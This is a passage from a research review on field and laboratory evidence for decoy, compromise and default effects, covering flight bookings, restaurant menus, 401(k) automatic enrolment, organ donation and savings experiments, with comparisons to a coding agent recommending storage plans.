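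Across more than 140,000 searches, the extra recommendation generally did not raise the share of users who booked or move bookings towards the target. The number of options, the similarity of the target and competitor, the money at stake and the type of device did not explain the null result. The data also include searches that ended without a booking, so the experiment avoids the forced choice that limits most questionnaires.

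This is a serious problem for the view that decoys work whenever people can compare options by numbers. Price and duration are both numbers, and the decoy appeared in a short list with a cheaper, faster flight. However, a slower, more expensive flight may leave at a better hour, so some travellers would not consider it worse. The full results below the recommendations may also have contained dominated flights in every search, in which case the experiment tested the effect of promoting a decoy rather than having one on the menu.

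The flight site resembles a coding agent more closely than a shop does, because both use software to pick a few options from a long list and show them to the user. If the result carries over, adding Legacy to a short list of storage plans would do little to increase the share of users who choose Fast.

Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, reached the opposite conclusion, but their main estimate is not credible. They worked with pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They randomly chose artists with two plans to receive emails encouraging them to add a third that cost more than the better plan but offered the same rewards. Only 4.4% of the artists who got the emails added such a plan, compared with 0.9% of those who did not.

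The method estimates the effect of the plan itself by attributing the whole difference in sales between the two groups to that gap of 3.5 percentage points, which multiplies the difference by almost 30. Among artists in the middle half by previous sales, the estimated effect was 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales. This means that sales became more than 300 times as high, but Kato and colleagues read it as an increase of about 5.7%.

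The emails may also have prompted artists to promote their pages, in which case the estimated effect for the few who added a plan would include the extra sales from that promotion. The analysis also left out artists who had no sales before or after the emails, which could have made the two groups less comparable. An attraction effect should mainly move people from the cheaper plan to the target, but sales rose because the artists gained supporters, and spending per supporter did not change significantly. Some fans may also be happy to pay 1,000 yen for a 500-yen plan's rewards to support an artist, and for them the extra plan is not a decoy.

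In the same site's ordinary records, new subscribers did choose the target over the competitor more often when the artist had added a decoy, as expected, though the difference was smaller among those who supported many artists. But the artists chose whether to add a decoy, and those who did may have promoted their more expensive plans in other ways at the same time.

### Whether shoppers have to notice that the decoy is worse

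A shopper who never compares the decoy with the target has no obvious reason to respond to it. The laboratory results in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects* fit this. In a simulated grocery shop, both the attraction effect and the compromise effect shrank as the menu grew from three options to nine. With nine options, the attraction effect was larger when the list was sorted by an attribute than when it was in random order. We would expect the low detection rates for diamonds on a site with 100,000 stones.

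Supermarket wine is a harder case because shoppers can see the price but may find little information about quality on the shelf. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so their menu for each purchase was the set of wines bought in the same shop on the same day. They used average ratings on Vivino, a wine-rating app, as a proxy for quality.

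The analysis then covered 20 pairs of popular wines, each with one cheaper wine and one higher-rated wine. A wine did roughly 1% better against its rival when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on the menu. Frequent wine buyers were less affected, which fits the idea that decoys mostly influence people who do not know the options well.

It is unclear what these shoppers could have noticed. The comparison used an average of the other wines, so there may have been no single bottle that shoppers could recognise as the worse one, and most of them presumably did not look up the ratings. Differences in stock could also explain the result. The more expensive wine of a pair can count as dominating only where the other wines cost even more on average, and shops with such a selection may attract customers who spend more. That would produce the same pattern as a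 decoy effect. Devine and colleagues compared only the sales of the two wines in each pair, so the result concerns relative share and does not show a violation of regularity.

Noticing that the decoy is worse may well be necessary, but the flight experiment suggests that it is not sufficient. The diamond and flight results may differ because a diamond buyer who finds a better stone for less money learns something useful about prices in an unfamiliar market, while a traveller who sees that one flight is slower and more expensive than another learns only which flight to ignore. None of these field studies varied how easy it was to see that the decoy was worse, so they cannot settle the question.

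### Middle dishes on a restaurant menu

Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher (2016), in *The Compromise Effect in Action*, collected the bills of a restaurant in rural north-eastern Germany from 2002 to 2009. The bills recorded 88,113 orders of main dishes. The restaurant used 21 menus over that period. Each grouped its dishes into six categories, such as fish and steaks, and listed them from cheapest to most expensive.

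Nine changes come close to an experiment. In each, the restaurant added one dish at the cheap or expensive end of a category and left the prices and order of the others alone. The largest case, by number of orders, went as follows:

| Dish | Before (4,265 orders) | After (5,367 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 26.7% | 24.8% |
| Second | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Third | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| New, most expensive | – | 9.5% |

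The third dish was no longer the most expensive, and its share rose by 1.7 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant, and it violates regularity if customers' tastes were the same in both periods.

The dish that was no longer at the end gained absolute share in eight of the nine cases, but only two of the gains were significant, one of them only at the 10% level. Pinger and colleagues put the average effect at around five percentage points, but the simple average of the nine changes in absolute share is 1.6 points. As in the questionnaires, the gains were larger when measured relative to the other original dishes.

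Moving away from the end of the list seems to have mattered more than being in the middle. In all nine cases, the next dish along, which had not been at the end before, lost share. An analysis of the whole menu likewise found that being the most expensive dish in a category lowered a dish's chance of being ordered by about 20%, roughly as much as a one-euro price increase, while being the cheapest or in the middle made no significant difference. Simonson and Tversky found the reverse polarization, in which people avoided the low end of the menu.

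The exceptions were the most expensive traditional and vegetarian dishes, which sold better when listed last, and the cheapest venison dish, which sold better when listed first. Pinger and colleagues suggest that diners were comparing dishes across the whole menu, where the cheapest venison is still a mid-priced meal. An option at the end of its own list can therefore be ordinary in a wider one, and whoever sets the menu may not know which comparison people are making.

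Nobody randomised these menus. They changed with the seasons, and customers' tastes may have changed too. The owner had not heard of the compromise effect and set prices by adding a margin to costs, so deliberate exploitation is unlikely. In one of the nine cases, the new, most expensive dish immediately took 42% of orders in its category, so customers did not avoid it as an extreme option.

Popular dishes may have ended up in good positions, so Pinger and colleagues used outdoor temperature and each dish's previous position to predict its current one. They found that being at either end of the list reduced a dish's orders and being in the middle increased them. But the analysis assumes that temperature affects orders only by changing the menu, and hot weather may well put people off a heavy meal directly.

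The penalty for being the most expensive dish was statistically significant only on bills with more than one main dish, perhaps because people are more reluctant to order the most expensive dish in front of others. But people eating alone may behave the same way, since bills with a single main dish were only 7% of the total, and the estimates for them were imprecise but well away from zero.

### The second-cheapest wine

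Wine columnists often warn that restaurants overcharge for the second-cheapest wine because diners are embarrassed to order the cheapest. In *Is the Second-Cheapest Wine a Rip-Off?*, De Meza and Pathania (2021) tested this claim using 6,335 wines from the lists of 235 London restaurants. For the two-thirds they could match exactly, they compared the restaurant's price with the lowest shop price.

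The average wine cost about four times its shop price. The percentage mark-up was low on the two cheapest wines, highest around the middle of the list and lower again at the top. The second-cheapest wine had a significantly smaller mark-up than the next four, so the warning is wrong, at least for these restaurants.

If restaurants were profiting from a taste for middle options, we would expect high mark-ups on mid-priced wines. De Meza and Pathania show that ordinary pricing can produce the same pattern. A low margin on the cheapest wine attracts diners who would otherwise not order wine, and a low margin on the most expensive wine leads some diners to trade up without leading anyone to trade down.

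They also compared 85 wines that appeared on more than one list. A wine cost less where it was the cheapest on the list, but otherwise its rank made no clear difference to its price. Restaurants chose their own lists and prices, so neither was randomly assigned, and the data don't show what diners ordered. Diners may still favour the second-cheapest wine. Restaurants might know about the habit but not exploit it, for fear that customers would notice the overcharging and lose trust in them.

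## Payroll records from retirement savings plans

The field evidence on defaults is much stronger than the evidence on decoys or middle options. Many American employers used to ask new workers to sign up for a retirement plan and now enrol everyone who does not decline. Payroll records show what people did before and after the switch. Participation usually rises by tens of percentage points within a year. Retirement savings rise much less in the long run, by about 0.6% of income in the most thorough study, because workers who had to enrol themselves catch up later and many people change jobs and withdraw the money.

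### How a 401(k) plan works

A 401(k) is an American retirement account offered through an employer. The worker picks a contribution rate, which is a percentage of pay, and one or more investment funds. The employer moves that share of each pay cheque into the account. Contributions reduce the worker's taxable income. Many employers match them, for example by adding 50 cents for each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6% of pay. The employer's money may take some years to vest, and a worker who leaves before then loses some or all of it. A worker who leaves can withdraw the rest, but owes income tax on it and, if younger than 59½, usually a 10% penalty. Moving the money to another retirement account avoids both.

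New workers save nothing under the traditional opt-in system until they sign up, whereas under automatic enrolment they contribute by default, at a rate and to a fund the employer has chosen. Workers can still choose any rate the plan allows, including zero. Some employers add automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate each year, usually by 1% of pay, unless the worker opts out. Since 2025, US law has required both features in most plans set up after 2022.

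### Workers hired just before and just after the switch

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment for employees who joined on or after 1 April 1998. By default, these employees contributed 3% of their pay, all of it to a money market fund, a low-risk fund that holds no shares. Madrian and Shea could compare them with employees who had joined during the previous year and had to sign up themselves.

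In June 1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled workers were in the plan, compared with 49% of the earlier group. This comparison understates the effect, because the earlier group had had about an extra year in which to sign up. A fairer one looks at both groups when they had been at the company for 3 to 15 months:

| After 3 to 15 months | Had to sign up | Automatically enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 37% | 86% |
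| Contributing exactly 3% of pay | 4% | 65% |
| Average rate among those in the plan | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Average rate among all workers | 2.7% | 3.8% |

Of the automatically enrolled workers, 61% had kept the whole default, staying in the plan and contributing 3% of their pay, all of it to the money market fund. Only 1% of workers hired before automatic enrollment had chosen that combination, so hardly any of the 61% would have chosen it without the default.

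The default also lowered some workers' contribution rates. If automatic enrolment had only turned non-savers into 3% savers, about 53% of the new group would have contributed 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so about 12% of these workers apparently contributed 3% when they would otherwise have picked another rate, mostly a higher one.

Automatic enrolment raised participation most in groups that had rarely signed up. The gap between the pay groups with the highest and lowest participation rates fell from 55 percentage points to 15 after the switch.

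The default's effect weakened over time. Over the first 15 months, the share of participants who had kept every part of the default fell from 92% to 57%, although hardly anyone left the plan. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, by Beshears, Guo and colleagues, tabulates later records from the same company. Automatic enrolment raised the average contribution rate by 1.8% of pay after one month, 0.8% after a year and 0.5% after 26 months.

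Madrian and Shea simulated 20 years of saving, assuming that nobody changed their contribution rate or fund. From about the sixth year, the typical worker had less money under automatic enrolment than under the old system, and after 20 years less than half as much. Workers at the 25th percentile of savings did better with automatic enrolment until about year 19. Madrian and Shea call this a worst case, because people do change their rate or fund, but a 3% contribution to a fund with low returns was a bad default for many of those who kept it.

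Automatic enrolment also raised participation at other companies. In the studies that Beshears and colleagues reviewed, the increase was 26 to 91 percentage points within a year and 12 to 36 points after two to five years.

### Requiring an answer

Opt-in plans also have a default, which is to save nothing. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large employer that at first required every new worker to state a contribution rate by a deadline, known as an active choice, and later changed to an opt-in plan. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that three months after joining, workers who had had to choose participated at a rate 28 percentage points higher than opt-in workers, who took two and a half years to reach the same level.

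The employer had not recommended a rate, so the 28 points cannot come from workers following a suggestion. Many of them evidently wanted to save but put off signing up under the opt-in system. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 points after six months. This suggests that it brings in more people than an active choice does, but the firms differ, so the figures don't show how many more. An active choice avoids bunching everyone at one rate, which matters where workers' needs vary widely.

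Much of the 401(k) default effect comes from workers who never get round to deciding, and that part may be absent when a coding agent stops to ask its user about storage plans. A worker can ignore an opt-in retirement plan for years, but the user usually has to answer before the agent continues. The user can still accept the default by pressing enter without thinking.

Preselected choices can also raise participation when workers still have to act to enroll. Two large employers gave workers who had not joined the plan a simple form. Ticking a box on it enrolled them at a preselected contribution rate in a preselected fund. Within three months, participation among these workers rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. In later work, forms with preselected rates of 2%, 3% and 4% were equally effective.

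### A default that most workers left

Within limits, raising the default contribution rate increases savings. When a US chemical company raised its default from 3% to 6%, participation did not fall, and the share of workers contributing 6% after 15 to 24 months rose from 24% to 49%, a default effect of 25 percentage points.

A British employer automatically enrolled new workers at a contribution rate of 12% of pay. Beshears and colleagues followed 671 people who joined in 2006 and 2007. After three months, 35% had never moved from the 12% default, and after a year, 25% still had not. In comparable studies of 3% defaults, between 33% and 71% of workers were at the default after roughly a year.

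Workers who changed their contribution rate made large changes. After a year, 31% of all the workers were contributing 4%, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed, and 10% were contributing 18%, the rate that earned the largest employer match.

The same workers were far more likely to keep the default fund, a mix of bonds and shares, which 66% had kept for the whole year. Nearly half had changed only their contribution rate, while 7% had changed only their fund. Most people probably have some idea of how much pay they can spare but little idea of how to divide money between shares and bonds. The default fund may also have suited them.

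The study shows that a default contribution rate can lose its influence, but not how high the rate must be for that to happen. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so workers who stayed at the 12% default got no match. That made the default a poor choice for nearly everyone, apart from its size, and we can't tell whether workers left it because it was too high or because it earned no match. Beshears and colleagues also had no earlier group of workers at the same employer who had to sign up for the plan themselves, so the records do not show whether the 12% default raised savings.

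The workers who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than the relationship between pay and contribution rates among the other workers would predict. An analysis of how far people moved from the default suggests that 12% was not closer to the rate low earners wanted. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners face higher barriers to making an active decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise. Even if most people opt out of an extreme default, those who can least afford it may therefore stay.

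### From 2.2% of income to 0.6%

The purpose of a retirement plan is to have money at retirement, which participation rates don't measure. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the early effect of automatic policies lasts. They started with 86 introductions of such policies at about 200 firms and kept the nine that met their conditions, such as covering only new workers and not being followed by another automatic policy within the study period. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment, two added escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both at once. The study compares 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

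Choi and colleagues calculated how much each worker would leave in the retirement system on departure if investments always returned 5% a year. With the balance *b* measured as a fraction of annual pay, it grows each month *t* as follows:

b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t−1) + c(t) × (1 + m(t) × v) ÷ 12

Here *c* is the worker's contribution rate, *m* is the employer's match for each dollar contributed, and *v* is the fraction of the match that has vested when the worker leaves. After subtracting withdrawals, they converted the remaining balance into the constant contribution rate *c\** that would have produced it over *T* months with no match and no withdrawals:

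c\* = 12 × b(T) × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) ÷ (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Suppose a worker earning $30,000 a year contributes 3% of pay, gets a dollar-for-dollar match that vests after three years, and leaves after two. Contributions total 6% of pay, but the worker forfeits the match and keeps about $1,890, equivalent to a 3% contribution rate. Automatically enrolled workers with balances between $1,000 and $5,000 withdrew an average of 49% of their balance in cash when they left. If this worker did the same, the remaining savings would be equivalent to contributing about 1.5% of pay.

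A worker who leaves after six months keeps even less. The balance is then about $455, and automatically enrolled workers took 95% of balances below $1,000 in cash, mainly because employers could close these accounts without asking the worker. The remaining savings are equivalent to a contribution rate of about 0.2%.

The next table shows the results of the same reasoning for the nine firms. Each row adds one correction to the row above. The figures are gains as a percentage of income, adjusted for differences between the groups in pay, age, sex and length of employment.

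| What the estimate takes into account | Automatic enrolment | Escalation added later | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year only, with actual acceptance of escalation | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer money lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

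The estimated effect of automatic enrolment first falls because workers in the opt-in groups joined later or raised their contribution rates faster. Excluding unvested employer money lowers the estimate by about the same amount. Withdrawals account for more than half of the total fall. On average, workers took 42% of their balance in cash when they left a firm. This share was 8.5 percentage points higher in the groups with automatic policies, whose members more often left with small balances.

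Escalation loses most of its effect earlier, because workers turn it down. The 85% figure comes from a study that mostly observed whether workers had opted out before their first scheduled increase. In a wider sample of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Workers without escalation raised their contribution rates at a similar pace, so most of the increases would probably have happened anyway.

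NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), which summarizes the August version of the study, puts the gain from adding escalation at 0.3% of income. The December version lowers this to 0.2%. Acceptance of escalation is higher, at around 60%, in plans administered by Vanguard, a large investment company. Using Vanguard's rates raises the estimate to 0.9%, but this assumes that none of the additional increases would have happened without escalation.

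The gain of 0.6% of income is modest but not trivial, at about a fifth of what the comparison groups were saving after the same deductions. It is an unweighted average of four results ranging from 0.1% to 1.4%, so a firm with about 500 workers in the study counts as much as one with about 27,000.

At the largest of these four firms, automatic enrolment raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month, when workers first became eligible. The lasting gain in savings was 0.2% of income, because the default contribution rate was only 2% and about 80% of workers left within five years. A coding agent's developer who counts how often users accept the marked plan is measuring something like the initial rise in participation. That count doesn't show whether users still have the plan a year later or whether it suits their traffic.

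The defaults may have helped workers even if the lasting gains were small. A worker between jobs may need the money now more than in retirement, and without automatic enrolment might have had no savings to withdraw.

### What hiring cohorts can and cannot show

These studies assume that people who joined just before a policy changed show what later workers would have done without the change. Although the comparison is not randomised, it is more credible than comparing firms that chose automatic enrolment with firms that did not, because the employer, the funds and usually the match stay the same.

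The people a firm hires can change from one year to the next. At one firm that added escalation, average starting pay rose from $40,930 in the earlier group to $46,701 in the later one. The estimated increase in savings from escalation at that firm was 1.0% of income in a simple comparison of the two groups, but 0.2% after adjustment. Such an adjustment accounts only for differences that appear in the records. People hired a year apart also reach the same length of service at different points in the business cycle, which affects both their savings and their chances of losing their jobs.

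An employer may also change something else on the same date. The company that Madrian and Shea studied dropped its one-year wait to join the plan when automatic enrolment began. To check whether earlier access mattered, they compared two groups who had to sign up, only one of which had gained earlier access. About 49% of each group were in the plan after 15 to 27 months, so automatic enrolment probably explains nearly all of the rise in participation.

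Workers in the comparison group can respond to the new default even though it does not apply to them. Some of the company's earlier workers joined the plan only after automatic enrolment had begun for others. They had to choose their own fund, and they were much more likely to choose the money market fund than colleagues who had joined before the change. Madrian and Shea think these workers took the default as advice from the company. If so, comparing the groups understates the default's influence on people's choice of fund.

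The long-run figure of 0.6% also depends on an assumption about workers' later jobs, which no comparison of cohorts at one firm can test. Choi and colleagues observed each worker at a single employer for at most five years, then assumed that every later employer would have the same plan and that the worker would behave the same way there. But they cite Choukhmane (2024), which found that automatically enrolled workers were less likely to save at their next job if they had to sign up there. The lasting gain could therefore be even smaller where only some employers use automatic enrolment.

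### Whether the money is new

Payroll records from a 401(k) plan do not show whether workers paid for their contributions by spending less, running down other savings or borrowing. Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment had not reduced participation in the company's share-purchase scheme, but they had no data on the workers' other assets.

*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) used much fuller records from Denmark, with 41 million observations covering the whole population. When people moved to a firm that paid more into their pension, their total savings rose by more than 85% of the extra contribution, even though they could have offset it by saving less elsewhere. Tax subsidies, which work only if people act on them, raised total savings by one cent for each dollar the government spent, because most of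 those who responded moved money from one account to another.

Chetty and colleagues classify about 85% of Danes as passive savers, who ignore subsidies but save more when somebody contributes on their behalf. The other 15%, active savers, tend to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated. This supports the view that most people leave automatic arrangements alone, but it is indirect evidence on defaults because the study tested whether people offset an employer's contribution elsewhere in their finances, not whether they decline a preselected option.

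American workers look less passive in Choi and colleagues' data. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the workers still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. The two findings are compatible, because a person may occasionally change a contribution rate without working out how to respond to a tax subsidy or a new employer's pension.

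The best evidence on borrowing comes from Britain, where small employers had to start automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates, which avoids most of the problems with comparing hiring cohorts. According to the 2024 overview by Beshears and colleagues, each month of automatic enrolment raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 and unsecured debt by £7, so new borrowing offset about a fifth of the extra savings. People also became slightly less likely to default on loans and more likely to have a mortgage. Because a mortgage adds both a debt and a house, the effect on their overall wealth is hard to judge.

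## Experiments that vary which answer is preselected

Payroll records show that many workers keep a default, but give little evidence of why. Experiments can help explain it, because the researcher assigns the defaults and can vary how burdensome switching is or what motives the menu-setter has. In the most thorough field experiment, much of the default's effect seems to come from the effort of working out what one wants. Laboratory experiments show that people also treat defaults as advice. They discount that advice when the menu-setter's interests differ from theirs, but slightly less than they should.

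### Effort, advice and losses

Keeping a default spares people both mechanical work, such as filling in a form, and mental work, such as deciding how much to save. If effort explains the default effect, the effect should shrink when switching or deciding becomes easier.

People may also take a default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. If so, their response should depend on who set the default and what that person knows and stands to gain, and a default chosen by lottery should have no effect.

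A default can also serve as a reference point from which people judge gains and losses. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Suppose a user values the extra 5,000 reads a second that Fast provides at $45 a month and counts every loss double. If Fast is the default, moving to Cheap saves $50 but the lost speed feels like a $90 loss, so the user stays with Fast. If Cheap is the default, moving to Fast adds speed worth $45 but the extra $50 feels like a $100 loss, so the user stays with Cheap. This could happen even if switching took no effort and everyone knew the default was random.

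Jachimowicz and colleagues call these explanations ease, endorsement and endowment. All three can apply to the same choice, so showing that one matters does not rule out the others.

### Agreeing to donate organs and donating them

In the best-known default experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when not donating was the default.

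The default effect is 40 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the opt-in question. Compared with an active choice, making donation the default raised the share of participants who chose to donate by only 3 points, which could easily be chance, while making non-donation the default lowered it by 37. Participants could change their answer with one click, so the effort of switching explains little of the effect. The experiment does not show how much of it comes from participants treating the default as advice, from loss aversion, or from reluctance to think about death. Answering the question also did not make anyone a donor.

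These results suggest that requiring an answer might produce as many donors as an opt-out system. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Thaler and Sunstein speculated in 2008 that it would. However, a required question does not guarantee a decision. When Virginia asked its residents, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, also compared countries with different laws. Opt-out laws go with far higher apparent agreement, but the difference in donations is much smaller:

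| European countries | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who count as having agreed | 4% to 28% | 86% to almost 100% |
| Actual donors per million people, adjusted estimate | 14.1 | 16.4 |

Apparent agreement, as a simple average across countries, is more than six times as high under opt-out laws, while the estimated donation rate is 16% higher. The donation figures adjust for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, but governments did not choose their laws at random, so the countries may still differ in other ways.

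The agreement figures are also easy to misread. In an opt-out country, they include everyone who has not objected, even people who have never thought about the question. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely describing the figures as the percentage of people willing to donate.

A recorded agreement to donate organs does not by itself lead to a transplant, because families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and hospitals need staff and equipment to recover organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of later evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate, and stresses investment in health care. As with retirement plans, the default changes the recorded answer much more than the outcome it is meant to improve.

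### Savings accounts in Afghanistan

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment on why people keep defaults. The researchers worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which was introducing a savings account for its staff. They randomly gave about half of 949 employees a default contribution of 5% of salary and the rest a default of zero. Everyone could choose any rate from zero to 10%.

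They also randomly varied how much Roshan added to each employee's contributions. Employees could withdraw their own money at any time, but lost the match if they did so within six months. The shares contributing after two months were as follows:

| Employer's match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% of contributions | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
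| 50% of contributions | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Across all employees, the 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points. Blumenstock and colleagues judge the default to be worth about as much as a 50% match. That is roughly true for participation, but the default increased the amount saved by less than a 50% match did. Without a match, employees with the 5% default contributed an average of 2.4% of salary, close to the 2.6% contributed by employees with a 25% match and a default of zero.

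Employees had little reason to take the default as advice. Roshan told them at a compulsory training session that a lottery would assign their default and match. In the final survey, 75% said they believed the matches were random, 14% did not and the rest were unsure. Only six of 472 employees actively switched to 5%, so few treated it as a recommended rate. Most of those who opted in chose the 10% maximum. Defaults can therefore have large effects even when hardly anyone takes them as advice.

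The effort of switching does not explain much of the effect either, since employees could change their rate by telling human resources in person or by phone, email or text message. Forgetfulness also seems to have played only a small part, since only six of 224 employees switched after the researchers sent them a reminder with their current rate and the number to call.

Offering employees a telephone consultation about their savings worked better. The researchers made this offer to 469 randomly chosen employees, and it raised switching by 9 percentage points. Still, only 54 of them switched, and the rest kept the rate they had. Of the 54, 47 had asked the adviser to calculate what they would save at different rates. This suggests that having to do the calculation was an obstacle, though people who already meant to switch may have been more likely to ask for it.

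Blumenstock and colleagues think this mental effort matters so much because people put it off. In their model, changing the rate has a cost *c*, paid at the time, and a reward *v*, which comes later. The number β is the weight a person gives to anything in the future compared with the present. Today, the two possibilities look like this:

value of switching now = βv − c

value of switching later = βv − βc

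If β is below 1 and a short delay hardly reduces the reward, waiting looks better than switching now by (1 − β)c, where c is the effort of switching. With a β of 0.7 and an effort that feels like $10, that advantage is $3. Waiting looks better again the next day, so a person who does not foresee this can plan every day to switch tomorrow and never do it. If switching took no effort, waiting would have no advantage.

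The researchers estimated β by having employees choose between payments at different dates. Employees with a β of 0.67, near the bottom of the range, were about 9 percentage points more likely to keep the default than those with a β of 1.36, near the top. This supports the model, but β accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who kept the default. In another test, acceptance was 73% when the consultation offered was immediate and 79% when it was a week later. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

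Blumenstock and colleagues consider loss aversion a less likely explanation than procrastination but could not rule it out. An employee might come to see a drop in either the current saving rate or current take-home pay as a loss, and so resist changing the saving rate in either direction.

After six months Roshan ended the match and required every employee to say whether to continue. Among those who had started with the 5% default, 50% chose to contribute, compared with 40% of the others. So the earlier default affected an active choice. Employees who had started at 5% were also more likely to say they could afford to save, so some had probably learned from experience that they could.

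The active choice also showed that the earlier opt-in rate was a poor measure of what people wanted. Only one of the 161 employees with a zero default and no match (under 1%) had signed up in the first two pay periods. When everyone in that group still at the company had to answer, 34% chose to save. They had heard more about the account by then, but such a large rise is hard to attribute to information alone.

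### Defaults from someone who knows more

Whoever sets a default usually has a reason for it, and the chooser may try to guess that reason. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) presented participants with hypothetical policies and found evidence that people read a default as a recommendation. But participants in such surveys have no money at stake and may say they would follow advice that they would ignore in practice.

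Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, paid people for correct choices. In each round, a computer drew nine cards, each equally likely to be red or black. One participant, the chooser, saw two or five of the cards and then had to say which colour was in the majority. Another participant, the menu-setter, received a message that named the majority colour correctly 80% of the time, and then marked red or black as the default. The chooser could accept the default or opt out and pick a colour on another screen.

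Choosers earned 50 points for a correct answer. The researchers varied how the menu-setter earned points, and everyone knew the rules. With shared interests, the menu-setter also earned 50 points when the chooser was right. With conflicting interests, the menu-setter earned 50 points whenever the chooser answered "red", right or wrong. In a mixed condition, half of the menu-setters had shared interests and half had conflicting interests, and choosers did not know which kind they faced. The 288 participants each played 50 rounds.

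| Menu-setter's interests | Default matched the menu-setter's information | Chooser accepted the default |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the chooser | 98% | 90% |
| Mixed | 75% | 74% |
| Conflicting | 56% | 58% |

Accepting a default can be the best decision even for someone whose own evidence points the other way. Suppose the cards a chooser has seen suggest black, with a 69% chance of being right, and a menu-setter with shared interests marks red. The odds of red to black are then:

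(0.80 × 0.31) : (0.20 × 0.69) = 0.248 : 0.138

Red is therefore right about 64% of the time, so the chooser should accept it. If the chooser's own evidence were 94% reliable, red would be right only about 20% of the time, so the chooser should reject it. Choosers behaved much like this. Those with the best information almost always opted out when the default contradicted their information, and those who knew less relied on the default much more.

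In the mixed condition, how a chooser should respond to the default depends on its colour. A menu-setter who earns points only from red has no reason to mark black, so the chooser should fully trust a black default. A red default could come from either kind of menu-setter. If the self-interested half always marks red, a red default appears 90% of the time when red is right and 60% of the time when black is right. The chooser with 69% reliable evidence for black should then expect red to be right only about 40% of the time, and should opt out.

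Likewise, if a user choosing a storage plan knows that the agent's developer earns a commission on Fast, a default of Cheap is much better evidence than a default of Fast.

### How far people discount an interested party's default

The fall in acceptance from 90% to 58% does not measure trust directly, because someone who ignored the default completely would still agree with it about half the time. Also, a quarter of choosers had seen one red card and one black card, so they had no other information to guide their choice and lost nothing by accepting the default.

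Cases in which the default contradicted the chooser's own evidence are more informative. When interests conflicted, the model predicts that choosers whose evidence was 69% or 77% reliable would never accept such a default, but they did about 20% of the time. In the mixed condition, acceptance was 40% to 50%, compared with a predicted 20% to 30%. People clearly discounted defaults from interested parties, but most of those with middling information still trusted them somewhat too much.

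Some of this trust was justified, because some menu-setters marked black even though only red earned them points. Those who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire did so more often. But choosers whose evidence was 77% reliable did worse than they would have by following their own cards. Well-informed choosers lost almost nothing, and those with no useful evidence gained from having a default even when their interests conflicted with the menu-setter's.

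Discounting too little is probably more common outside the laboratory. The participants heard the menu-setter's incentives read aloud, answered questions to check that they understood them, and saw the correct answer after each round. A coding agent's user rarely has such help, and may never find out how Cheap would have performed.

*Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), the published and expanded version of this work, reports another experiment in which people followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. Defaults must therefore influence people beyond the information they carry. Effort and loss aversion could both explain this additional influence. The paper also includes a representative survey in which consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic, so the excess trust does not come simply from a belief that menu-setters are neutral.

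Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, argue that shoppers use what they know about sellers' tactics to interpret a default. Their account predicts that making an option the default can sometimes arouse suspicion and lower its share, which explanations based on effort or loss aversion do not predict.

Backfiring is easiest to explain when a seller misjudges how suspicious customers are. If customers reliably avoided the preselected option, a calculating seller would preselect one it did not want to sell. Altmann and colleagues' model therefore predicts that people will ignore defaults from a menu-setter with conflicting interests, even one who gains only when they lose.

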